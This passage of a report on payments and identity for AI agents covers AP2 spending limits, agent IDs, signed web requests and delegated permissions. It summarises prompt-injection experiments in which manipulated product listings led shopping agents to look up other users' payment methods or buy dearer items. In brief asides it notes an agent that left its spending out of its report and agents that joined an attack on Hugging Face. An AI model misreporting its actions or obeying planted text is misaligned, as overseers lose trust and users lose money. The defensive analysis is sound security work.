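The last row shows the weakness of limiting only individual transactions. An agent that may spend $50 at a time can spend $600 by making twelve payments. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the limit, because a seller might bill for items separately.

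AP2's *Payment Mandate* has one condition, an amount range, that limits a single payment and another, a budget, that limits the total over repeated payments. If the budget is $300 and the agent has already spent $280, a further $50 payment fails the check because it would bring the total to $330. An amount range of up to $300 would allow the same payment.

A budget only works, however, if there is a record of what the agent has already spent. If two providers each keep their own count, each may approve $300 and the agent can spend $600. The same can happen at a single provider if it checks two payments at once before recording either. Under AP2, the agent is not supposed to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, but the protocol also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so relying on it to follow this rule would be unwise. A single counter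 that every payment must pass through is safer, although it is also a single point of failure.

Budgets for each payee have a similar problem. An agent allowed $50 for each of ten payees can spend $500, and adding an eleventh raises the total to $550 without anyone changing a limit. Dakota, a payments company, therefore requires an overall ceiling before a user can add a payee to an agent's mandate. It also counts scheduled payments that have not yet gone out, since otherwise an agent could commit the same money twice.

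These figures are worst cases. If each of 1,000 agents had an independent 1% chance of wasting its whole $50 token, the expected loss would be $500. But agents built on the same model and reading the same website don't fail independently, so the worst case matters even when the average loss is small. A cap per principal also assumes that the issuer can tell which agents belong to the same principal, because somebody who opens five accounts may get five caps.

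### Tests with manipulated product listings

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) reports the first experimental attack on AP2, which targeted an earlier version of the protocol. The paper argues that mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that produces the mandate. Its experiment ran only ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes, and included no comparison with unmanipulated listings.

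Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger test on the unmodified sample agents from AP2 v0.2, with fictional users and payment details. The merchant could write whatever it liked in its product descriptions but could not change the user's request, the wallet or the agent's instructions. The researchers tried three kinds of manipulation:

| Effect of the manipulated text | Trials | Success rate |
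|---|---|---|
| The agent looked up another user's payment methods | 50 | 90% |
| The agent put together a cart that did not match the listing | 50 | 56% |
| The agent chose a dearer product because of a claim about the cheaper one | 90 | 73.3% |

The first two rates come from the small Gemini model that the sample agents use by default, and the third from its successor. The third manipulation worked on the default model in only 23.3% of trials. The researchers also improved their wording over several rounds, and the first manipulation's success rate rose from 32% in the first round to 90% in the last. These rates therefore apply to an attacker who keeps refining the wording.

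The third manipulation is the hardest to defend against because the text contains no instruction. It only states something about the products, such as their availability, and the agent draws its own conclusion. It succeeded in 23.3% to 73.3% of trials across seventeen Google models, and in 41.1% for GPT-5.5. The rate was only 1.2% for Claude Opus 5, which tended to check the claim with the merchant or suggest another product. Some models can evidently resist the manipulation, but greater capability doesn't guarantee it. Gemini 2.5 Pro is more capable than the sample agents' default model, yet the manipulation succeeded in 61.9% of its trials. A merchant or bank also usually can't choose which model a customer's agent runs on.

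Google's consumer assistant rejected the strongest claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed a similar claim in all twelve trials when it read the claim on a web page. It never recommended the more expensive product when the page lacked the claim. The samples are small, but the contrast is large, and an agent that shops online gets nearly all its product information from web pages.

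Louck and colleagues then checked how many bad purchases AP2's own limits would stop. They took manipulated purchases from tests of 27 models and ran them through AP2's checks for payees and amounts:

| Manipulated purchase | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to another recipient | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| Price raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A $349 maximum rejected all of them |
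| Unwanted item added without changing the total | 597 | The maximum accepted all of them |
| Dearer product promoted | 567 | A tight maximum rejected all of them, but a generous one would not |

This is good evidence that simple limits work against the errors they cover, but only if somebody fills them in. The sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves these conditions empty, and AP2's software treats an empty list as having no violations. Mandates also can't prevent the lookup of another user's payment methods, because it happens before any mandate exists. To prevent that lookup, the researchers propose a token tied to the user's login, so the agent never specifies an account.

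They also propose comparing the signed cart with a saved copy of the listing, which catches added items and changed prices. This check missed the third manipulation in all 68 carts they tested, because each contained a real product at its displayed price.

Louck and colleagues propose asking the user before the agent buys anything more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. This check flagged all 68 carts. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product where the user had stated no budget, but none of the eight where the user had stated one. They conclude that a stated budget removes the unnecessary interruptions without reducing coverage. That seems too optimistic for the flight, because the traveller's $300 limit would count as permission for a $290 fare even if a false claim had steered the agent away from a suitable one at $180.

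### Authorised payments that nobody wanted

A valid signature shows that a payment was authorised, but not that it was what the principal wanted. This mismatch can arise even before the agent starts shopping.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, identified 48 threats to AP2 v0.2, eight of which scored at least 7 out of 10 for severity in some type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant states in its catalogue that the purchase may need some headroom, and quotes a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent copies this range into the mandate. A second agent is supposed to flag any mandate that exceeds the user's limit, but a change to its prompt has made it too lenient. The confirmation screen shows the $80 maximum as headroom,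 the user approves it, and the merchant charges $80 for the same camera.

All the signatures in this case are valid and the charge is within the signed limit, but the mandate doesn't match the user's request. In AP2, the shopping agent drafts the mandate, so it helps write the limits on its own spending. Aviv and colleagues recommend that fixed rules, not a model, compare the mandate with the user's original limit. The confirmation screen should also show the exact maximum and indicate when payees are unrestricted. The case shows that this failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it would.

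Even a faithful mandate leaves the agent room to make choices the principal would reject. The traveller could reduce that room by specifying the airline, departure time and fare, but with enough detail the traveller has already chosen the flight and the agent only fills in the form. Since a mandate is useful because it leaves some choices open, it makes sense to set hard limits on the details where a mistake would do the most harm, such as the total, the recipient and the date, and to accept some bad choices about the rest.

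Mandates also serve as evidence in disputes. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that resolving a dispute requires establishing what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. Signed mandates and receipts can help establish all three. If the airline charged $340 against a $300 limit, the mandate supports the traveller's case. But if the agent bought a poor flight for $280, the airline can use the same mandate to help show that the traveller had authorised the purchase.

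### Getting the money back

The cost of a wrong payment also depends on whether anyone can reverse it. Card networks have rules for chargebacks, in which the cardholder's bank takes a disputed payment back from the merchant. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the merchant remains the official seller and processes the payment like any other order, so a customer can ask for a refund as usual. AP2 defines the evidence for a dispute but leaves the process for resolving it to others.

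Bob Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, told LaMontagne in *AI Agents Want to Shop for You* that companies are still negotiating whether and how existing card rules on chargebacks and fraud should apply to agents. A stolen token looks like ordinary fraud. A purchase that the agent was allowed to make but the traveller didn't want is harder to classify, and the traveller may have to depend on the airline's refund policy, which may offer nothing for a non-refundable ticket.

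Forkast reports that x402 stablecoin payments settle on a blockchain. Once a payment is final, no bank can reverse it, and the payer gets a refund only if the recipient sends a new payment, which a thief won't do. Finality also protects sellers from customers who receive something and then dispute the charge.

Being able to dispute a payment hardly matters at 32 cents, because the dispute would cost more than the payment. The wallet's balance matters more, because an agent stuck in a loop could make about 155 such payments from a $50 balance before anyone noticed. If the 1,000 agents paid by card and their principals recovered 60% of the money, the worst-case loss would fall from $50,000 to $20,000. If the money went to thieves in final transfers, the loss would stay at $50,000. So an agent's wallet should have tighter limits when its payments are final, and a $300 flight is better bought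 with a card.

Somebody also has to notice a wrong payment before they can dispute it. OpenAI's agent left its spending on Sepolia out of its report, so an agent's own report is not a reliable alert. It would be better for the bank or wallet company to notify the traveller after each payment, as many banks already do for card payments.

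## What an agent ID identifies

A spending cap for each principal works only if the bank can tell which agents belong to the same principal. An airline needs similar information to block a faulty agent or find out who sent it. Both need an identifier, a name or number that refers to one particular thing. It's usually obvious what a person's identifier refers to, but an agent's could refer to at least five different things.

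### Model, product, instance, key or principal

Suppose an agent books a seat to Chicago, cancels it, and does this forty times in an hour. What the airline can find out depends on what carries the identifier:

| What carries the identifier | What the airline could learn | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Which known weaknesses the agent may have | Which of perhaps millions of agents this is |
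| The deployed product | Which company runs the agent and could shut it down | Which customer's copy it is |
| The running instance | Which copy made the bookings | Who pays for the damage |
| A cryptographic key | Whether the same key signed all forty requests | What software used the key, or how many copies of it |
| The principal | Whose bookings these are | Which of that person's agents made them |

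If the airline blocks the model, it turns away every customer whose agent runs on it. If it blocks the traveller, it also stops any well-behaved agent the traveller has. Blocking the instance is the most precise response, but the traveller could start another in seconds.

The incidents of 2026 show why this choice matters. Some of the agents that read the message board at OpenAI joined the attack on Hugging Face, while others refused. An ID for the model could not have distinguished the agents that attacked from those that refused if both ran on the same model. In AISI's hacking exercise, later agents reused an earlier agent's accounts, so anyone who identified agents by their accounts would have blamed the wrong agent.

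*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) takes a legal approach to the problem. In its example, a household lets an AI assistant improve its internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent named in the logs. Even the number of agents is unclear. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent because they started out identical, or as eighteen because each had its own task and memory.

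Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that might be useful in law. "Thin" identity connects an action to a human principal. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the unit that misbehaved. An identifier for each instance helps with thin identity but doesn't provide the thick kind, since a thousand instances may share one goal and not be deterred by a penalty on one of them. They would therefore attach identity to a new kind of company, owned by identifiable humans and run by AI systems. Thick identity is much more speculative, because it assumes that agents have goals stable enough for legal penalties to influence.

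### An identifier plus information

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of what an ID for an AI system would contain. The first part is an identifier, a unique string that refers to one instance of the system. The second is a set of attributes, which can include any information that could help someone decide how to deal with that instance, such as its past incidents or the name of the company running it.

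An instance here is roughly one conversation. Asking ChatGPT to regenerate an answer creates a new instance, because the conversation now has two possible histories.

The paper's main comparison is with aircraft. A Boeing 747's tail number leads to that aircraft's own maintenance and incident records, while other information applies to every 747. An agent's ID could similarly have two parts, in the form "system:instance". The flight agent's ID might be "flightbot-3:82f6", and every copy of the product would share the first half. The paper suggests starting by linking three things to the ID: the system card (the developer's report on the system and its tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that this instance came from or created.

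Existing tools don't do this. A service can give each customer's software a token, but the token usually identifies a user or device only at that service. If the flight agent misbehaved at an airline and then at a hotel, the two businesses could not tell it was the same agent. The agent's software could also put a product name in each request, but anyone could copy it.

The aircraft comparison has an obvious weakness, because agents can be copied much faster than aircraft. An aircraft's number is also painted on it, whereas an agent's identifier is just text in a message. Chan and colleagues describe three ways an attacker could exploit this: altering an ID on its way to the airline, forging one in somebody else's name, or attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures can protect against all three, but they can't make the ID's attributes accurate. As of April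 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, so even a secure link to the card would have led to an outdated document.

### Identity binding, certification and agent IDs

*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the 2025 paper by a partly overlapping team, separates three notions that people often run together when they talk about an agent's identity. Chan and colleagues define them as follows:

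- **Identity binding** is a process with two steps: authenticating a legal identity, such as that of a person or a corporation, and linking it to an agent, an agent instance or its actions.
- **Certification** provides assurance about an agent's operation, behaviour or properties. It requires tools for making, verifying and revoking certificates.
- **An agent ID** is, at minimum, a unique identifier for an agent instance. It may also contain other information, such as certificates or a bound identity.

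When the agent books the flight, identity binding would establish that the traveller is accountable for the booking. A certificate might confirm that the agent's software asks a person before every purchase. The agent ID would show which copy of the agent made the booking, and could also include the identity binding and the certificate.

Any of these can exist without the others. When an agent uses the traveller's airline login, the booking is bound to the traveller, but nothing identifies the agent. An instance can also have an ID even if nobody has checked who its principal is. The bound identity doesn't have to be public, since an intermediary could hold the traveller's name and release it only for something like a court case.

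They also expire at different times. The traveller is still responsible for the ticket after the agent shuts down. A certificate about the agent's behaviour may go out of date while the agent is still running, because the agent keeps reading new material and may gain new tools.

### Copies, forks and very short lives

Suppose the provider makes a thousand copies of the flight agent to search for fares in parallel. Each copy should get its own ID, linked to the original's. The copies start out identical, but they read different pages, and text planted on one page might hijack the copy that reads it. The airline should be able to block that copy without blocking the other 999.

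A hash of the model, which is a fingerprint of its internal numbers, can't distinguish agents that use the same model, because they all have the same hash. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a partial identifier for this reason. A name stored with the agent doesn't work either. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) points out that anyone who copies an agent's folder to a second server copies its identifier too. Copying the folder also copies any private key in it, so each copy of the agent needs a new key.

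Copying an agent shouldn't multiply its permissions, or each of the thousand copies could spend the same $300 mandate. Zhao and Zhao deal with this by letting only one copy at a time act with the agent's authority. Their software enforces the rule among copies that cooperate, but a stolen copy with working credentials could ignore it until somebody revoked those credentials.

An ID should also split when an agent forks, that is, when one history continues in two directions. The traveller might continue a half-finished conversation in two versions, one for Friday and one for Saturday. Both contain everything the agent read before the split, including any planted text. The 2024 proposal therefore gives each branch its own ID with a link to their common ancestor, so an investigator who finds a problem in one knows to check the other. If the traveller closes the conversation and reopens it the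 next day, the ID should stay the same, because there is still only one history.

When two agents merge, perhaps because two travellers want to plan a trip together, the merged agent needs a new ID linked to both original IDs. If the original agents keep running, they should keep their IDs. The links raise a privacy problem, since a business that deals with the merged agent might learn about incidents involving either traveller's original agent. A provider can record only the forks and merges that happen in its own software, so if a user combines agents from two companies in a separate program, neither company may know.

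Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) want an ID system to work both for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds and for agents that exist for 20 years. A very short-lived agent's ID should lapse as soon as the agent ends, so that nobody can use it for new requests. The record of what the agent did should last much longer. If the agent booked a flight, for example, the provider should keep the record at least until the trip is over and the traveller can no longer dispute the charge.

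Registering a short-lived agent can easily cost more than the agent is worth. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) measured an average registration time of 15.37 seconds on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, and estimated a cost of $0.88 per agent on the real one. An agent that exists for 20 milliseconds would take nearly 770 times its lifetime to register, and registering a thousand of them would cost $880. A provider can generate identifiers on its own servers far more cheaply. If an agent only reads one page and reports back to its parent, an entry in the parent's log is probably enough. An agent that books something or contacts a stranger should have an ID that outsiders can check.

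### A new model under the same key

Changing the model is the hardest case because the proposals differ on how to treat it. According to Chan and colleagues, a system's identifier should change whenever the underlying model does, so ChatGPT with GPT-4 and ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 are different systems. Zhao and Zhao hold that an agent remains the same agent when its model changes. They define a persistent agent as P = (I, M, B), where I is its recorded identity, M its memory and unfinished work, and B its code, tools and policies. This definition excludes the model, the computer it runs on, and the chat app people use to reach the agent.

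Zhao and Zhao have some practical evidence that this kind of continuity is possible. They moved a working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Claude, and it kept its identity, memory and task records. In a supervised test, five round trips between Codex and another system, Muse, all succeeded on the first attempt. Their procedure stops the old copy before it activates the new one, so the two don't act at once. These tests show that the records survived, but Zhao and Zhao don't claim that the agent behaves the same afterwards.

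An agent may behave very differently after its model is replaced. In Louck and colleagues' shopping tests, false product claims misled GPT-5.5 far more often than Claude Opus 5. If the provider replaced Opus 5 with GPT-5.5, the traveller's agent would still remember the aisle seat and the half-finished booking. The airline would see the same key and a valid signature, but the agent would be far easier to fool.

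The traveller and the airline need different things from the ID. When the agent's model is replaced, it seems best to keep the identifier for the instance, change the part that names the system, and cancel any certificate based on tests of the old model. The two-part format of 2024 allows this. The airline should also be able to see the change, since a record that carried over without notice would credit the new model with the old one's good behaviour.

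Asking an agent who it is does not establish its identity. Zhao and Zhao warn that an agent in a fresh session may give the name of its model or software instead of its own. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents keep to a declared identity when the model changes, measures how faithfully an agent describes itself and keeps its commitments. It treats proof that two runs belong to the same security principal as a separate problem, so an agent could get a perfect score while somebody else held its key.

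### Sub-agents

The flight agent might create one sub-agent to compare fares and hire another company's agent to find a hotel. The flight agent keeps its ID throughout. The fare agent should get a new ID that is linked to its parent's and expires when the fare comparison is done. The hotel agent should keep the ID it already has, because it has its own provider and other customers. Both sides should record the hotel job, so that a complaint about the booking can lead back to the traveller's agent.

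*IDs for AI Systems* illustrates the value of these links with a phone scam. A user's agent creates many sub-agents, possibly through several AI companies, and each one calls victims through a telephone service. The service stores the sub-agent's ID with every call. When victims complain, the police can follow the links from the calls to the original agent and then its user. Chan and colleagues claim only that this would save investigators time compared with tracing internet addresses. The trail also ends at any company that doesn't issue IDs, unless the telephone service refuses calls from agents without one.

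In the home network story, such links could have shown whether the unidentified agent in the logs belonged to the household's group, but not whether any person had been careless.

### AgentDID and the claimed model

If an ID names a model, the airline has to trust whoever recorded the name. Xu and colleagues tried to replace some of this trust with tests. In their April 2026 design, the person or company that sets up an agent creates two key pairs. The agent signs everyday messages with an operational key, while only an administrative key can change its identity record. Someone who stole the operational key could impersonate the agent but could not change that record, and the owner could replace the stolen key.

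An issuer then tests the agent and signs a credential with the results. Other agents make further checks when they meet it:

| What the check covers | How it works | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| The claimed model | The issuer sends a new prompt and looks for the model's watermark, a hidden pattern in its text, in the answer | Before the issuer signs the credential |
| The claimed tools | The issuer sends test queries to each one | Before the issuer signs the credential |
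| Control of the key | The agent signs a random number that the other party has just chosen | At the start of an interaction |
| Readiness | The agent completes a small task with its tools, such as summarising a text and computing its hash, within a time limit | Before the work begins |
| Memory of the conversation | Both parties compute a hash of the conversation and compare the results | When the work depends on earlier messages |

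The model check is the weak point because it happens only once. If the provider replaced the model a week later, the credential would still name the old one. The readiness task wouldn't reveal the change, since many models can summarise a text and call a hashing tool. The watermark shows only that the claimed model wrote the answer to the issuer's prompt, so the issuer has to assume that the same model will choose the flights. The method can't work for models without a suitable watermark.

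Xu and colleagues prove that their design is secure if the issuer is honest, the watermark is sound and nobody can forge signatures. Their experiments measured speed and cost, but not how often the issuer would catch a false claim about a model. A full check took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents or fifty pairs were running it. That delay would be acceptable before an agent books a flight, but not before it opens each page.

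A hijacked agent could pass every check in the table because it would still have its key, tools, model and memory of the conversation.

### The ABCD model and swaps after registration

Ramil and colleagues address the gap that AgentDID leaves, a change of model after registration. Their framework, from October 2026, divides an agent's identity into four layers:

- **A, algorithmic:** the hash of the model, its architecture and its version.
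- **B, behavioural:** measurements of how the agent performs over time, such as its response time and how often it refuses requests.
- **C, cryptographic:** a unique identifier and the keys that go with it.
- **D, delegation:** the human owner, what the agent may do on the owner's behalf, and for how long.

Layer C identifies the individual agent. Layer A records which model it is supposed to run, but outsiders can't repeat that check later, because they would need access to the model itself and its owner wants to keep it secret. The framework therefore looks for a swap in layer B. For each measurement, it compares the observed value with a baseline and raises an alert if

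|observed − baseline| > τ

where τ is the permitted difference. In their worked example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. They set τ at three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. When the response time rises to 280 milliseconds, the difference of 80 sets off an alert. A rise of 30 would not.

Ramil and colleagues prove that this method detects a swap, but only if the new model pushes at least one measurement past its limit. The proof depends almost entirely on that condition. They acknowledge that it is an empirical assumption, and they don't test how many real swaps would meet it. Response time seems a poor guide to the differences that matter most to an airline. A model that is much easier to mislead might answer just as quickly, and a slow network could trigger an alert when nothing has changed.

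More measurements would help, but each one exposes more about how the agent works, which competitors could use to reconstruct a trading strategy. Some agents may also act too rarely to provide a reliable baseline. Unlike a trading agent, which acts all day, a traveller's agent might book three flights a year.

Hardware attestation like Airlock's could provide more direct evidence, but Ramil and colleagues left out the hardware it needs so that their framework would work on ordinary machines. A flight agent usually calls a model on the developer's servers, so the attestation would have to cover those servers too. Until developers offer that, an airline can be fairly sure which key signed a request, but it mostly has to rely on what the provider says about the model.

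### A known agent can still be a bad one

Even a perfect ID would establish only which agent is making the request. That agent could be careless, hijacked or working for a fraudster. A clean incident record is also weak evidence that an agent is trustworthy, because an agent that started yesterday has one.

Hadfield and colleagues propose an identifier that connects the agent to a responsible person through a registry, and a separate "agent profile" containing information that might justify trust, such as the models the agent uses, the tests those models have been through and what the principal has authorised. Businesses would choose how much information to ask for. An airline selling a $280 ticket might only confirm that the identifier exists, while a bank could ask for the principal's name before letting an agent open an account.

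The profile is only as reliable as the checks behind it. A certifier can establish which tools an agent has, or whether a person reviews its purchases, but nobody can currently certify that the agent will never break a rule. The sample credential in *AgentDID* gives an agent a score of 0.785 on AgentBench, a test of how well agents plan and use tools. An airline could infer little from that score about whether planted text could hijack the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests a more up-to-date certificate, for which a third party searches the agent's history for prompt injections just before a transaction. The third party would have to read everything the traveller had discussed with the agent, and its detector would still miss some attacks.

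Certificates can even attract untrustworthy customers. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites but often didn't check their privacy policies, though it claimed to. A 2009 study found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. If agent certificates had the same problem, an airline that relaxed its checks for certified agents would be worse off than one that ignored the certificates.

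## Proving who sent a request and who authorised it

An agent's incident record or certificate is useful to an airline only if the request the airline has received really comes from that agent. Anyone can copy an agent's ID, and a genuine agent may request something that the traveller it acts for never allowed. So the airline needs evidence of who sent the request, and separate evidence that the traveller authorised it.

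### Labels and addresses

Most websites recognise automated visitors by their user-agent label and their IP address. The user-agent label is a line of text that names the program, such as "FlightBot 1.2". Any program can send any label, so the label doesn't prove who sent the request. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, also point out that an agent running in an ordinary browser may need to give the browser's name so that pages display properly, even if it is meant to identify itself as an agent.

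The IP address, the numeric address a request comes from, is harder to fake because the site's reply goes back to it, but it is poor evidence of who is responsible. Many agents run on rented machines, so the address belongs to a cloud company, which may rent it to somebody else next week. The agent's provider can publish a list of the addresses it uses, but there is little evidence that it controls them. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner. A provider could also agree on a password with each website, which might work for a few partners but not for the whole web.

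The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a replacement called Web Bot Auth. Its *WG Action* (2025) announced the working group in October 2025, and the IETF planned to send the group's specifications for approval by April 2026. Meunier, of the network company Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, were still revising the main draft in September, so the details may change. The draft builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 standard for signing parts of a web request.

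Some sites may not need to know who sent a request. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a way to separate wanted from unwanted automated traffic and limit its volume without tying a request to a specific sender. That could be enough for an airline's fares page, but an airline usually needs to know more when it takes a booking.

### A signed request, step by step

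Suppose the flight agent asks the airline's site for Friday's fares. Under Web Bot Auth, the agent's provider owns a private key, and the agent's software uses it to add three lines to the request:

- Signature-Agent gives the web address where the provider publishes its public keys.
- Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the times when the signature was created and expires, and the fingerprint of the key.
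- Signature contains the signature itself.

The signature does not have to cover the whole request:

| Part of the request | Must the signature cover it? | What could happen if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the airline's site | Yes | The signature would also work at other sites |
| Address of the provider's key list | Yes | Somebody could substitute another provider's address |
| Creation and expiry times | Yes | The signature would never go out of date |
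| Method (asking for a page or submitting something) | No | A signature for reading a page would also fit a form |
| Address of the page | No | The signature would fit any page on the site |
| Contents of a submitted form | No | The passenger's name could change |

Meunier and Major make signing a message's contents optional because most automated traffic only asks for pages, and because an agent would have to hold a long message in full before it could compute its fingerprint. That is reasonable for a fare search, but for a booking the agent should sign everything in the table, and the airline should refuse a request that leaves anything out.

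When the request arrives, the airline's software checks it as follows:

1. It reads the address of the key list and the fingerprint of the key.
2. If it has no recent copy of the list, it fetches one from the provider's site over an encrypted connection.
3. It finds the key with the matching fingerprint in that provider's list. If it searched by fingerprint alone, it could credit the request to the wrong provider.
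4. It confirms that the current time is between the creation and expiry times.
5. It rebuilds the signed text from the request as it arrived and checks the signature with the public key.

The result is "verified" if everything matches and "invalid" if a check fails. If the software can't get the key list, the result is "unverified". The airline shouldn't treat this as either "verified" or "invalid", since the provider's server may be down. An unsigned request gives the airline no information about the sender, because most requests from both people and programs have no signature.

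A verified result shows that someone with a key on the provider's list signed the covered parts. The identifier is the address of the key list, so the provider can replace its keys without losing its reputation. It publishes the new key beside the old one for a while, then removes the old one. If every customer's agent signs with the same key, the airline learns which company runs the agent but not which copy is calling. The provider could add a signed line containing the agent's instance ID, but the airline would have to trust the provider to fill it in correctly.

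The system also works only for agents whose providers want them to be recognised. A provider with a bad record can abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this because they aim to let honest agents build up a record. An airline should therefore treat an unfamiliar address with about as much caution as an unsigned request.

### Time limits and one-time values

An encrypted connection hides a signature from most outsiders, but any proxy that decrypts the traffic can copy the signature. Someone with a copy can resend it until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, which is fine for collecting news articles but far too long for buying tickets.

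A one-time value, or nonce, can stop reuse within that period. The agent includes a random number in what it signs, and the site refuses any later request with the same number. In the June version of their draft, Meunier and Major asked agents to include a nonce, preferably 64 bytes long. In the September version, they leave the decision to each site.

Storing the nonces takes little space. If an airline receives 100 signed requests a second and each signature is valid for an hour, it has to store 360,000 nonces, or about 23 megabytes. With 24-hour signatures, that rises to 8.64 million nonces and about 553 megabytes. Coordinating the servers that check them is harder. If the airline has servers on three continents and each keeps its own record, a copied request could succeed once on each continent. Each server also has to look up and record a nonce in a single step, or two copies that arrive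 together may both be accepted.

A site can issue its own number instead of relying on one the agent chose. It rejects the first request, sends a fresh number and asks for a new signature that includes it. This adds a round trip, which hardly matters for a purchase but would be a nuisance on every page.

Sites can also check one signature and then give the agent a session cookie. This saves work, but anyone who steals the cookie can use it without the private key. Meunier and Major warn that the cookie should not last longer than the signature or permit more than the signature covered.

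### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops tell approved shopping agents from other automated visitors. The protocol uses Web Bot Auth for signatures. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, agents must also pass Visa's vetting before they receive a key. Visa hosts the list of public keys, so a shop that finds an agent's key there knows Visa has approved the agent.

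The agent's requests carry information about its intent, the customer and payment. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that a tag inside the signed data shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The airline could show its fares to any registered agent and apply stricter checks when the tag changes to paying. The protocol also requires a nonce, a value that can be used only once. Cloudflare can run all the checks for the airline, including checking that the nonce is new and the tag is valid, so the airline doesn't need to change its systems.

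In Lohe and Allen's sample browsing request, the signature is valid for one hour and covers the site and page address, but not the request method or any contents. The protocol has further signatures for customer recognition and payment. Mastercard, whose Agent Pay works similarly, tells merchants to verify the signature on the payment details separately and to check that a nonce is bound to those details. Merchants should still make these checks even when the signature on the web request is valid.

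Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* states that checking the signature ensures that a request is "authentic, unaltered, and comes from a trustworthy source". The signature supports the claims that the request is authentic and that its signed parts are unaltered. The claim that the source is trustworthy depends on Visa's vetting, which took place before the agent read any of the web pages it has visited today.

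Cloudflare plans to offer a setting that lets all agents registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's other bot protection and firewall rules. This would be convenient for shops that block most automated traffic but want to sell to agents. It would also make a stolen registered key much more useful to a thief, who could get past those defences too. Sites would be safer if they kept limits on unusual behaviour, such as forty bookings and cancellations in an hour, for registered agents as well.

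### Three tokens for one permission

A tag that marks a request as a payment records what the agent intends to do. To confirm that the traveller authorised the payment, the airline needs evidence from the traveller. Payment mandates provide that evidence for purchases, but an agent might also need permission to change a seat, read an itinerary or cancel a ticket.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general scheme that lets an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has granted the permission the agent is using. If a traveller simply gives an agent their airline password, the airline can verify none of this, because it cannot tell the agent from the traveller.

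The scheme extends two widely used systems. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to another, for instance so that a calendar app can read an itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds information about who the user is, and many sites use it to let people log in with a Google account. A company that confirms users' identities this way is called an identity provider. The traveller logs in to the identity provider, registers the agent there and issues a permission. Registration could happen automatically when the traveller creates the agent.

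The airline receives three tokens:

| Token | What it contains |
|---|---|
| User ID token | Information about the traveller, signed by the identity provider |
| Agent ID token | An identifier for the agent, and perhaps its capabilities, limitations and links to other systems |
| Delegation token | Fingerprints of the other two tokens, what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check for revocation, all signed by the traveller |

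The fingerprints tie the permission to one person and one agent. Without them, an attacker might attach the traveller's genuine permission to a different agent.

The tokens can also record an agent's limits, which the airline could not otherwise know. South and colleagues give a medical example in which a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to use everything in the record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so its diagnosis leaves out the video, and the doctor overlooks a standard warning that the agent did not use all the information. If a token had recorded this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

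Writing the limits on an agent's authority is harder than signing them. South and colleagues distinguish between limiting resources, such as accounts and files, and limiting tasks, such as "draft a financial report". They recommend using resource limits as the foundation, because ordinary software can enforce a list of resources exactly, while tasks are often too open-ended to specify. The user can describe the limits in everyday language, then review the exact rules that a language model produces from the description. But users may miss errors in a long list of rules, and if the same model also reads web pages, text planted there could influence the translation.

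The airline also has to enforce the limits in a delegation token. If its software checks only that the signature is valid, an agent whose token permits only seat changes could still cancel the booking.

### A narrower permission for a sub-agent

The same structure can extend to sub-agents. Suppose the flight agent creates a sub-agent to watch one airline's fares and hold a seat when a good one appears. The sub-agent doesn't need to buy anything, so the flight agent gives it less authority than the traveller gave the flight agent:

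| | Traveller's token for the flight agent | Flight agent's token for the sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Signed with | The traveller's key | The flight agent's key |
| Recipient | The flight agent's public key | The sub-agent's public key |
| Actions | Search, hold, buy | Search, hold |
| Highest fare | $300 | $250 |
| Airlines | Any of three | One of those three |
| Expires | Midnight | 3 p.m. |
| Further delegation | One more level | None |

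At 2:30 p.m., the sub-agent asks the airline to hold a $240 seat. It sends both tokens with the request, along with the ID tokens they refer to. The airline then works back from the request to the traveller:

1. It checks the signature on the request with the sub-agent's public key, which it takes from the flight agent's token.
2. It checks the signature on that token with the flight agent's public key, which it takes from the traveller's token.
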